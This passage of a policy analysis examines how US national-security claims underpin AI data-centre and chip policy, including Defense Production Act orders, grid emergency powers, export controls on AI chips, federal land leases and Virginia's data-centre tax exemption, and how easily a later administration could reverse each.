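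Some money has since been paid out. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest payment was for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump made a further finding on petroleum the same day, a week after Vice President JD Vance had promised DPA help for a Texas refinery. Fuel prices had risen sharply during the war with Iran. Officials can therefore justify a security finding partly by AI while DPA money goes to projects that have little to do with AI.

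The determinations have no end date. A later president could rescind them, and they would be of little use if Title III expired or its fund ran out of money. Purchase commitments the department already signed would remain as contracts.

### Can a DPA order override state law?

The more ambitious claim about the DPA is that an order under Title I can displace state law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president and federal agencies on the law, reached that conclusion in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law*, issued on 3 March 2026. This displacement is called preemption, and it comes from the clause in the Constitution that makes valid federal law supreme over state law.

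The case concerned Sable Offshore, which leases the Santa Ynez Unit, an oilfield in federal waters off California with an estimated 904 million barrels in place. Sable wanted to restart production and move the oil through a pipeline onshore. It complained that California was blocking it with a new statute, a slow decision on an easement through a state park, and other measures. A consent decree, which is a settlement that a court can enforce, also gave the state fire marshal authority over restarting the pipeline. Sable asked the Energy Secretary to order it to operate. Such an order would nominally compel the company, but Sable wanted one because it might free the company from state law. The office accepted Sable's account of the facts without being able to verify it.

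The office reasoned that a president's order has the force of federal law if a statute authorises it, so it had to show that the DPA authorises an order to produce oil. Title I lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities, and the act defines services to include any effort needed for production. The office therefore argued that the president can allocate productive capacity and so command its use, although most readers would take "allocate" to mean sharing out what exists. It also relied on the power to put some contracts ahead of others and on the separate power to maximise domestic energy supplies, which requires no finding about national defence.

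A valid order could then override state law in two ways. The president could name the state rules that Sable should disregard, or he could order immediate production, which would override any state rule that made obedience impossible. The liability shield supports both, because it protects a company from "damages or penalties" that result from obeying a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The office thought that this protection covered penalties under the consent decree. It also thought that courts probably could not use the ordinary statute for challenging agencies to review the finding of necessity.

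The office left some limits in place. It could not say how far an order would reach until one was drafted. A hypothetical conflict would not be enough to override state law, and an order would not necessarily override a state rule if Sable could obey both. Courts could still decide whether a president's action was constitutional. A legal analysis in the National Law Review, *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* (2026), adds that, apart from the consent decree, the opinion does not settle how such an order would affect federal environmental laws.

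The opinion sets out the executive branch's view of its own powers. It guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, which may disagree. The National Law Review analysis expected litigation because the argument is new. The office cited two federal trial courts that had accepted a similar argument from Tyson Foods, which was sued under state law after keeping meat plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic. In other cases against Tyson, two federal appeals courts found that the company had not been acting under federal direction, although they were deciding only whether the cases belonged in federal court.

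California, or any state in its position, could challenge the office's reading on several grounds. The reading is plausible in wartime terms, but it depends heavily on the verb "allocate", which is an odd word for a power to command production, and judges now look for the best reading of a statute without deferring to the executive. The Supreme Court has also asked for clear permission from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic and political importance. And the shield mentions damages and penalties but not injunctions, so a state might ask a judge to stop the work without seeking to punish anyone.

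The opinion does not mention data centres, but its reasoning could apply to them because the act defines facilities to include all types of buildings. Suppose the president ordered a company to add computing capacity for the national defence and a county refused to rezone the land. The company could still obey by building in another county, so the two commands would not conflict. An order that named the site would conflict with the county's refusal, or with a state moratorium that blocked the site. The easier route, through energy supply, would suit a power plant or transmission line but hardly a data centre, which uses electricity rather than supplying it. For the data centre itself, the president would need to make the finding about national defence, and the security label would matter a great deal to that finding.

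### The emergency over foreign grid equipment

Security law can also make construction harder. On 26 August 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14420, which declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the network of large generators and high-voltage lines. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.

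Steptoe's *Executive Order 14420 National Emergency Declaration Imposes New Restrictions* explains that the ban applies to particular equipment only after a second finding, in which the Energy Secretary determines that the equipment poses an undue risk to national security. The order then prohibits anyone from buying, importing, transferring or installing it. The secretary must also look for risky equipment already on the grid and recommend a response, such as monitoring, isolating or replacing it.

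The ban on power equipment applies to suppliers with ties to any of 24 countries and to transactions begun after the date of the order (Martin, *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, 2026). It excludes local distribution networks and transmission lines below 69 kilovolts (Morgan Lewis, *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer*, 2026). Large data centres usually connect at higher voltages, so the ban could well cover their transformers and substations. According to Conventus Law, the detailed rules are due within 120 days, which means by 24 December 2026.

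According to the law firm Pillsbury, the White House gave the growing dependence of AI and data centres on reliable power as one reason for the order. In April, Trump had found that the country relied too heavily on imported grid equipment and waited too long for it. A ban on some of those imports could make developers wait even longer for equipment such as transformers until American factories expand. The order therefore protects AI infrastructure but does not ease regulation for developers.

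An emergency of this type ends after a year unless the president renews it. He can end it sooner, and Congress can end it by a resolution that he may veto. Trump issued a similar order in May 2020, which Biden suspended on his first day in office. Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* finds that the two orders address the same core risk and rely on the same statutes.

### Emergency orders that keep power plants open

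Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a law from the 1930s, lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run during a war or an electricity emergency. To declare an emergency, the department must find a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or a similar cause, but it does not have to cite national security. The order binds the plant's owner and the grid operator. It also protects the owner from liability if obeying means breaking an environmental rule, and the owner can recover its costs, usually from electricity customers. An order that might conflict with environmental law can last at most ninety days, but the department can renew it.

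Before 2025 the department mostly used this power during storms, heat waves and other short crises. In an April 2025 order on the grid, Trump told the department to use section 202(c) more. In May it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open eight days before its owner planned to close it. A week later it did the same for two oil and gas units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of November it had renewed each order twice. Mercom India's *Trump Restricts Use of Foreign-made Equipment in US Power Grid* reports that the White House credits the April order with saving 17,000 megawatts of power plants.

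Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2025. The dispute is over what counts as an emergency. The department cites the risk that demand will exceed supply, while the challengers reply that the owner had planned the closure for years and that regulators had approved it. If a foreseeable shortage counts, the growth of data centres could justify emergency orders for as long as it continues.

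The ninety-day limit still has some effect. To keep a plant open for eighteen months, officials need seven consecutive orders, each with a fresh finding that a challenger can attack. A successor who opposed the policy would only have to stop issuing orders. The owner might then close the plant, or might keep it open if high demand had made it profitable again.

### What critical-infrastructure status does

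Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. An individual data centre could meet that definition. Presidents have also grouped critical infrastructure into sectors. Obama listed sixteen in 2013, and Biden kept them in 2024. Data centres are not a separate sector, though many fall within information technology or communications. Trump's permitting order of July 2025 did not change this and does not contain the phrase "critical infrastructure".

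The status mainly gives a company contact with a responsible federal agency, warnings about threats and mostly voluntary help with security. A 2022 law also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to require many companies in the sixteen sectors to report serious cyber incidents. The status does not override zoning, shorten an environmental review or entitle a data centre to electricity before other customers.

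Making data centres a new critical-infrastructure sector could still help officials use other powers. The Defense Production Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, so an official who wanted to put a data centre's transformer order ahead of others would have an easier argument if the site met the definition of critical infrastructure. But the Act has its own definition, so officials would not need to create a new sector first.

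One administrative argument for giving data centres a separate sector is that a single agency could examine weaknesses that cut across the present divisions, such as several hospitals and banks relying on one campus, or one campus relying on a single substation. The Iranian strikes in the Gulf showed that damage to a building can interrupt services in ways that software defences cannot prevent. However, the agencies for energy, communications and information technology already cover most of these risks, and a fourth set of meetings and reports could blur responsibility. A separate sector would also group a site that trains an experimental model with one that runs emergency calls, although losing the first might harm only its owner.

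There is a stronger case for better protection than for a new label, since officials could already examine the most important sites without one. The label's larger effect might be political. A developer could tell a county board that the federal government regards its industry as critical, and a board without a lawyer might not realise that the label had not changed its zoning powers.

### How easily could a successor end these powers?

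In principle, a new president could stop using every one of these instruments on the first day. They differ in what happens if the new administration does not act, and in how much work remains after the president signs off on ending them. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to end.

| Instrument | If the successor does nothing | What it takes to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power-plant orders | Each lapses within 90 days | No action |
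| Grid-equipment emergency | Lapses after a year | No action, or a new order |
| Justice Department opinion | Stays on file, with no effect unless someone issues a DPA order | A decision not to use it, or a new opinion |
| July 2025 permitting order | Continues | A new order, then slower changes to any agency rules |
| DPA determinations of 2026 | Continue while Title III has authority and money | A new determination; signed commitments remain |
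| Main DPA powers | Expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them | Repeal or expiry, though a president can decline to use them |
| DPA liability shield | Continues indefinitely | An act of Congress |

The powers that depend most on an emergency are the easiest to end, because Congress set time limits on them. The permitting order, which needs no security finding for a large data centre, would outlast them by default. The liability shield is the only one a president cannot undo, and it protects acts a company has already taken under an order. If Sable pumped oil under a DPA order that a court later struck down, the shield could still stop California from collecting penalties for that period.

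Congress could make ordinary permits harder to reverse than any of these powers. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a permitting bill that two Republican and two Democratic senators unveiled on 30 September 2026. It would limit later administrations' ability to reverse or block approved energy and infrastructure projects, except in specified circumstances, and would make data centres pay the transmission costs their demand creates. If the bill passed, permitted projects would have protection that a new president could not revoke, with or without a national-security label.

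## Have security-based AI infrastructure policies survived so far?

The presidency has changed parties once since the United States began restricting AI chip exports on security grounds in 2022. When Donald Trump took office in January 2025, he inherited an order on AI infrastructure that was six days old and chip export controls that were more than two years old. His treatment of them is the best evidence so far of how well such policies last. But Trump supported the AI infrastructure buildout at least as strongly as Joe Biden had, so the policies have not yet been tested by a president who opposes it.

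### What Trump kept from Biden's infrastructure order

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), on 14 January 2025. He argued that building AI at home would keep adversaries from using powerful systems against the country and would avoid dependence on foreign infrastructure. He told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites on their own land, if possible, and to lease them to companies through a competition. He aimed for construction to start by 1 January 2026 and for the sites to be fully operational by the end of 2027. The companies would have had to accept a long list of conditions in exchange for land and faster permits.

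Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, in a single sentence of a new order that gives no reason for the revocation. The rest of the new order, as printed in the Federal Register, addresses many of the same subjects as the one it revoked.

| Subject | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Sites from Defense and Energy | Sites from Interior and Energy, plus leases on military bases |
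| Environmental review | Existing and new exemptions, mainly for federal sites | Existing and new exemptions for any qualifying project |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched to the site's use hour by hour | No clean-power condition; gas and coal equipment qualifies for help |
| Labour | Credit in the competition for prevailing wages, apprentices and union agreements | No terms |
| Costs | Developers pay for land, reviews and power lines | No such rule; Commerce organises loans, grants and tax incentives |
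| AI models | Operators agree to government evaluations | No terms |
| Site security | Technical standards and limits on risky investors | General references to protecting national security |

The policies of opening federal land to AI infrastructure and speeding up approvals survived, and Trump offered the easier reviews to many more projects. Work on federal sites hardly paused between Biden's order and Trump's. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Energy Department asked companies how to develop AI infrastructure on its land (Pillsbury, 2025).

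The conditions did not survive. A Republican president was always likely to drop the clean-energy and labour terms, but Trump also dropped most of the security terms, even though he kept the security argument for building data centres. Biden had based those terms on the same argument, and they would have required operators to protect their models from theft, report their investors and give the government access to their models for national-security work. Agencies can still write such terms into a lease, but the president no longer tells them to.

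The order lasted six months, but its main aim is still policy. The aim's survival is poor evidence of lock-in, because Trump wanted data centres on federal land and would probably have offered it even if Biden had never signed anything, which would put *L* close to zero. The order's conditions had no time to gain defenders. Trump removed them five months before the target date for starting construction, when probably no workforce or power contract depended on them.

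One of the conditions is now returning, more because voters are angry about electricity prices than because of security concerns. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that the Senate passed a permitting bill on 19 November 2026 that would make data centres pay for their energy and for upgrades to the transmission network. The administration has also backed a voluntary pledge by large technology companies to cover such costs.

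### Chip controls under Biden

The older policy, on chip exports, has changed direction several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its first broad restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set limits on processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. The bureau also restricted chipmaking equipment. Its stated aim was to slow the modernisation of China's military.

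A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the limits. Chip designers had been able to comply by slowing the links between chips while leaving each chip's processing power largely intact. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the bureau replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, which is processing power relative to the chip's area. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips to China through intermediaries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) again gave China's military as the reason.

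The Biden administration's last major step, and its most ambitious, was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. The administration published it on 15 January 2025 on grounds of national security and foreign policy. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for eighteen close partners and limits on quantity for many other countries. It also covered the internal parameters of some advanced models.

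Biden's officials said they had consulted Trump's incoming team, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). But companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May, so the new administration could drop it before then.

### How Trump loosened them

In the week of that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and intended to rescind it. The department's official reasons were that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports that American allies and AI companies had pressed for the change.

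The older controls on China stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the bureau took a harder line on China in the same announcement. The bureau warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law and told exporters to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies.

Policy on Nvidia's sales to China was less steady. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the administration required a licence for it because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump confirmed a deal that gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. Jensen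 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had personally lobbied Trump to loosen the restrictions, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 to selected Chinese customers, again for a share of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new approach into a rule on 15 January 2026. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China, but under the new rule it would judge each application on its merits.

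The rule requires that sales to China not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, and that buyers prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. It also caps a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States, which is generous for a policy that began as an attempt to deny China such chips. If Nvidia shipped a million of one model to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total.

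The administration also traded away a control that was not specific to AI. Its Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on certain restricted lists, to stop those businesses from buying through subsidiaries. On 30 October 2025, soon after issuing the rule, the administration agreed to suspend it for a year. In return, China suspended its licensing regime for rare earth exports, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year Following U.S.-China* (2025).

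### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country's data centre. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, drew public attention to this practice. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, while the company says its business is lawful. In November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive. The following week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access.

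The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The companies covered are those with headquarters or a parent company in Macau, China or any of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the number of chips in the cluster on which xAI trained Grok 4.

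Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Data centres that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. It formally rescinds the diffusion rule, which the government had said eighteen months earlier that it would not enforce.

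In some respects the replacement is stricter than the rule it rescinds. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that under the diffusion rule, companies could have exported more than twice the computing power of the new limit as a small order, without a licence. The administration, which had rejected Biden's rule as too burdensome, set a lower limit, though for a narrower group of customers.

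The official reason was security, but officials disagreed about whether to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual disclaimer for an agency's own rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of moving too slowly against Megaspeed. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

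Members of Congress had also pressed for this change. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by late November. The Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party praised the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

That unfinished bill could make the rule easier to overturn. The bureau used to say that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It then supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute authorizes the whole rule, and a company that loses Chinese customers could challenge the rule in court on that ground.

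### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after the rule took effect, Trump said at a White House briefing that he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He then said "If they do that, they can", but that they would face a "tremendous tax", according to The Post Millennial's *Trump will NOT allow US companies to build overseas data centers*. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". He mentioned a project in Finland, where Google plans to invest $15 billion.

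Trump said he had not yet told his own officials about the idea. No rule had followed by late November, and he had not named a legal power he would use. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that a tax would need approval from Congress. The statement therefore created no policy to reverse, although it may have made some companies hesitate.

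Trump's 20 November proposal also contradicted his own policy. On the day he signed the July 2025 permitting order, he signed another order to promote exports of American AI systems. Under that programme, the Commerce Department supports packages of chips, data-centre services and models for foreign buyers, many of whom will want to run them in their own countries. The rule that had just taken effect exempts American companies from the new licence requirement in the five named countries, so it favours American ownership of data centres there, which the proposal would penalise.

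Both positions have a security argument behind them, so companies cannot safely infer from the rivalry with China what the government will do next.

### Do controls change because nobody defined the threat?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) offer an explanation for this instability in *The LLM Mirage*. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. By their account, this belief entered policy because officials worried about AI that could help to make biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks, but intent and likely use are hard to measure. Officials instead wrote rules about chips, which are easy to count and inspect. Biden's 2023 order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the October 2022 controls set limits on chip performance.

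However, no one defined "weaponisation" precisely enough for evidence to show whether a given chip or model qualified. When a company asks for a higher limit, officials have no agreed test to apply. The two sides instead discuss sales, jobs and diplomacy, which can be measured, and bargain over the limit. Gupta and Reddie cite two cases. The government withdrew the diffusion rule because it burdened industry and diplomacy, without addressing the misuse that the rule was supposed to prevent. It also allowed the H200 sales in return for a share of revenue.

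Their second case is stronger. A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to an army, so if the H200 was too dangerous to sell in November 2025, the payment did not make it safe in December. The November 2026 rule also fits their account, because it followed a scandal about diverted chips and officials did not produce a new assessment of what Chinese companies could do with 750 H100s.

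Gupta and Reddie also argue that limits on chips miss many of the dangers. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with the controls, and Ukraine's army uses small AI models on processors about fourteen times less powerful than an H200. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by an actor's intent or a system's demonstrated ability to cause harm, and testing systems against regularly updated benchmarks. Officials would change the limits when test results changed.

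The Affiliates Rule is a problem for their explanation. It had nothing to do with computing power, and it set a clear test of whether businesses on the lists owned at least half of a company. The administration still suspended it for a year to secure supplies of rare earths, so vague definitions cannot have been the reason. It seems more likely that Trump could bargain with the rule because the executive branch had made it and could suspend it without asking Congress. The same is true of the chip limits. A precise definition of weaponisation would have made the H200 decision more embarrassing, but it would not have stopped a president who wanted the sales unless Congress had written it into law.

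The bureau also made the controls stricter in October 2023, so not every change in the limits was a concession to industry. It changed its measure of chip performance because companies had found a way around the old one. Even if officials had never defined weaponisation, their purpose was definite enough for them to see that the first version was failing.

An undefined threat may also help controls last. If nobody has defined success, nobody can show that the controls have succeeded and are no longer needed. The bureau described its 2026 rule as a "logical extension of existing controls", and its aim is so broad that it could describe many further rules the same way. Gupta and Reddie blame this lack of definition for unstable limits, but it could also make the whole system hard to end.

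### The controls that outlasted the change of party

Policy over the same four years can also be seen as fairly stable. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and that was still true in December 2026, under a president who cancelled much of his predecessor's AI policy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for other countries of concern. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), licence requirements already covered about 40 countries before the rule added five more. The part of Biden's system that Trump removed was the newest, and no company had ever had to obey it.

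This reading is correct about the legal requirement, but how much a licence requirement restricts trade depends on the officials who decide on applications. An exporter applying to sell an H200 to China could expect a refusal in 2025, but in 2026 could expect officials to consider the application. The requirement survived, but its effect weakened considerably, a change that is missed if durability is measured only by whether the rule is still in force.

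It is also hard to show that the surviving part is locked in. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that Trump has defended selling China less advanced chips, calling it "a good thing". But he has shown no wish to sell China the best ones, and many members of Congress think the controls are too weak. On this evidence, those in power would choose the core of the policy again, so it has persisted without being locked in.

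Officials repeatedly changed policy but kept citing security. In July 2025, Trump used it to justify replacing Biden's infrastructure order with one that kept few of its conditions. Lutnick argued that security was a reason to allow the H20 sales rather than block them. The January 2026 rule allowed H200 sales but barred military users, and in November the administration cited security again when it tightened access.

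Officials came closest to dropping the security argument in May and October 2025. In May, they gave only commercial, administrative and diplomatic reasons for withdrawing the diffusion rule, but they issued the warning about Huawei's chips at the same time. In October, they suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for rare earths, but did not repeal it. They did not say in either case that China's access to American technology had stopped being a danger. They treated security as one interest to weigh against others, as governments do in ordinary policy. Under securitisation theory, one would expect much less bargaining over a threat to national survival.

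## What stays in place after a policy is repealed?

Donald Trump could revoke Joe Biden's infrastructure order with little disruption in July 2025 because companies had built almost nothing under it. The next president to change course will inherit signed leases, half-finished data-centre campuses and power lines that somebody has to pay for. How much of a policy's results survive its repeal (its "outcome immutability") depends on what companies have built, how long it lasts and who has promised to pay for it.

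### How long the assets last

Computer equipment is the most expensive part of a data centre and the first to wear out. Operators typically replace it every three to five years, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Tax Exemption Changes Still Holding Up Virginia Budget*. The buildings last much longer. OpenAI has agreed to rent 17 of them at a campus in Ohio for 20 years each, according to Baxtel's *SB Energy*, so both sides must expect the buildings to be useful for at least that long. Gas-fired power plants commonly run for 30 years or more, and high-voltage lines for 40 or more. A policy that lasts for one presidential term can therefore leave behind power lines that stay in use for decades.

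Power contracts tend to run for ten to twenty years, long enough for a lender to recover the cost of a plant. Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent monitor of the electricity market in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, has proposed 15-year contracts between data centres and new power plants. Land leases can run longer, and the terms of tax agreements vary by legislature.

### An illustration: what a $45 billion campus has left to recover

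An invented campus shows how these lifetimes combine. It costs $45 billion: $30 billion for chips that last 5 years, $12 billion for buildings that last 20, and $3 billion for a power plant that lasts 30. Under straight-line depreciation, each asset loses the same amount of value every year. The owner's unrecovered cost after *t* years, for the first five years, is

*U(t)* = 30(1 − *t*/5) + 12(1 − *t*/20) + 3(1 − *t*/30)

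in billions of dollars. After year 5 the chip term stays at zero unless the owner buys new chips.

| End of year | Chips never replaced | Chips replaced every five years at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45.0 billion | $45.0 billion |
| 3 | $24.9 billion | $24.9 billion |
| 5 | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion before replacement, $41.5 billion after |
| 8 | $9.4 billion | $21.4 billion |
| 10 | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion before replacement, $38.0 billion after |

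The split between chips and everything else is close to the split in real projects. At a planned $100 billion campus in Paducah, Kentucky, the developer Brookfield expects 30 percent of the money to go to construction and power and the rest to equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026).

Repealing the policy costs least before anyone builds. After that, it costs least just before the owner replaces the chips, when the owner has $11.5 billion to lose in this example. If the government waits until the new chips arrive, the owner has almost four times as much to lose. Whether the campus is five or ten years old makes much less difference.

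A large campus may never reach such a low point, however, because its buildings open in different years. Suppose the owner divides the same chips into five batches worth $6 billion each and replaces one batch a year. The unrecovered cost of the chips then moves between $12 billion and $18 billion while the replacements continue. In year 10 the owner would still have $20 billion to $26 billion to recover on the whole campus, compared with $8 billion if all the chips had reached the end of their lives together.

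These balances measure what the owner has spent, which can differ greatly from what it would lose. Chips can move to another site, and a power plant with a grid connection can sell to other customers. But an owner who expected large profits would lose those too. Chips may also lose most of their market value well before the fifth year, and the balance would then overstate the loss.

### Leases on federal land

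The July 2025 permitting order directed agencies to offer land to developers, but the agencies' authority to lease that land comes from older statutes. If a later president revoked the order, agencies could still legally sign new leases.

In February 2026 a subsidiary of SB Energy, a developer working with Japan's SoftBank, leased 189 acres of a former uranium-enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, for the first data-centre building there. In the first phase of the lease, the company studies feasibility, permits and design, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The wider plan includes 10 gigawatts of new generation, nearly all of it from gas, and $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations that SB Energy has promised to pay for, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The campus also includes private land, as ConstructConnect notes, so a president who ended the federal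 lease would not control the whole site.

A finding about national security has legal force here. The law on surplus Energy Department property, which OpenJurist reproduces, limits a lease to ten years, but the energy secretary may include an option to renew for longer after finding that the lease would promote national security or be in the public interest. OpenAI's 20-year tenancy in a building on the federal plot would need such a renewal.

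The default terms for military land are stricter. Under the statute on FindLaw, a lease may last no more than five years, and the military must keep the right to revoke it at any time. A secretary can waive either limit by finding that doing so would promote the national defence or be in the public interest. Waiving the right to revoke matters more for lock-in, because the government gives up its power to end the lease at will. But both statutes accept a public-interest finding in place of a national-defence one, so an administration could sign the same leases without ever mentioning China.

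The Army's plans depend on those waivers. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle for a project on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne for one on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) puts the leases at 50 years, ten times the default. Both selections were conditional, and the Army and the companies still had to negotiate the terms, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026).

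Several other federal projects have ended or stalled before anyone signed a lease. The Energy Department promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, but by the following August it had turned to Ohio and Kentucky and was not accepting the proposals it had asked for (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The government also offered a site at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, but no company bid by the May deadline (Miller, *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*). Counting the sites the government has offered would therefore overstate how much it has committed.

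Baxtel dates the Portsmouth buildings from 2028 to 2032, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected end of construction at Paducah. When the next president takes office in January 2029, some of this work would be finished and much of it under way. Stopping a running site then would be close to as expensive as it ever gets, because its chips would be nearly new, but it would still be early enough to stop later phases.

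Paducah also shows how long the remains of a security programme can last. The enrichment plant there shut down in 2013, but the Energy Department expects to be cleaning up the site until 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to WTOP News. A data centre leaves no comparable contamination. The Army has also made its developers responsible for removing their buildings, which limits what taxpayers might inherit.

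### Virginia's attempt to end a tax exemption

Virginia has gone further than the federal government in testing whether it can withdraw a benefit from data centres already operating. Since 2008 it has exempted qualifying operators from sales tax on computer equipment. To qualify, an operator must usually invest at least $150 million, create at least 50 new jobs at one and a half times the average wage, and sign an agreement with the state's development agency (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The exemption runs until 30 June 2035. Companies that invest at least $35 billion in new projects can keep it until 2040, and those that invest $100 billion can keep it until 2050.

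The exemption also covers replacement equipment, so the state keeps losing revenue even if nothing new is built. At Virginia's rate of 5.3 percent, the hypothetical $45 billion campus would save about $1.6 billion on its first chips and about the same again when it replaces them in year 5. Legislators had expected the state to forgo about $1.5 million. By fiscal year 2025 it was forgoing between $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion, according to WHRO's *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* (2026).

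In early 2026 Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, tried to end the exemption in January 2027, eight years before it was due to expire. The House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger, also Democrats, wanted to keep it. Partly because of the dispute, the legislature ended its session in March without a budget.

The companies had little protection in their contracts. The standard memorandum of understanding (MOU) that each company signs provides that a new end date "will be read into, and will be deemed to amend, this MOU". Defenders of the exemption therefore relied heavily on arguments about Virginia's reputation. Curry Roberts, a former state commerce secretary, argued that a state can act legally and still damage its relationship with business. Compass Datacenters had already said it would redirect all further investment to other states.

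In June the legislature kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity use from July 2026 to June 2028. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year, about a third of what the exemption cost in 2025. Lucas accepted the compromise to prevent a government shutdown, according to Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026). Another senator, Danica Roem, promised to try again in 2027.

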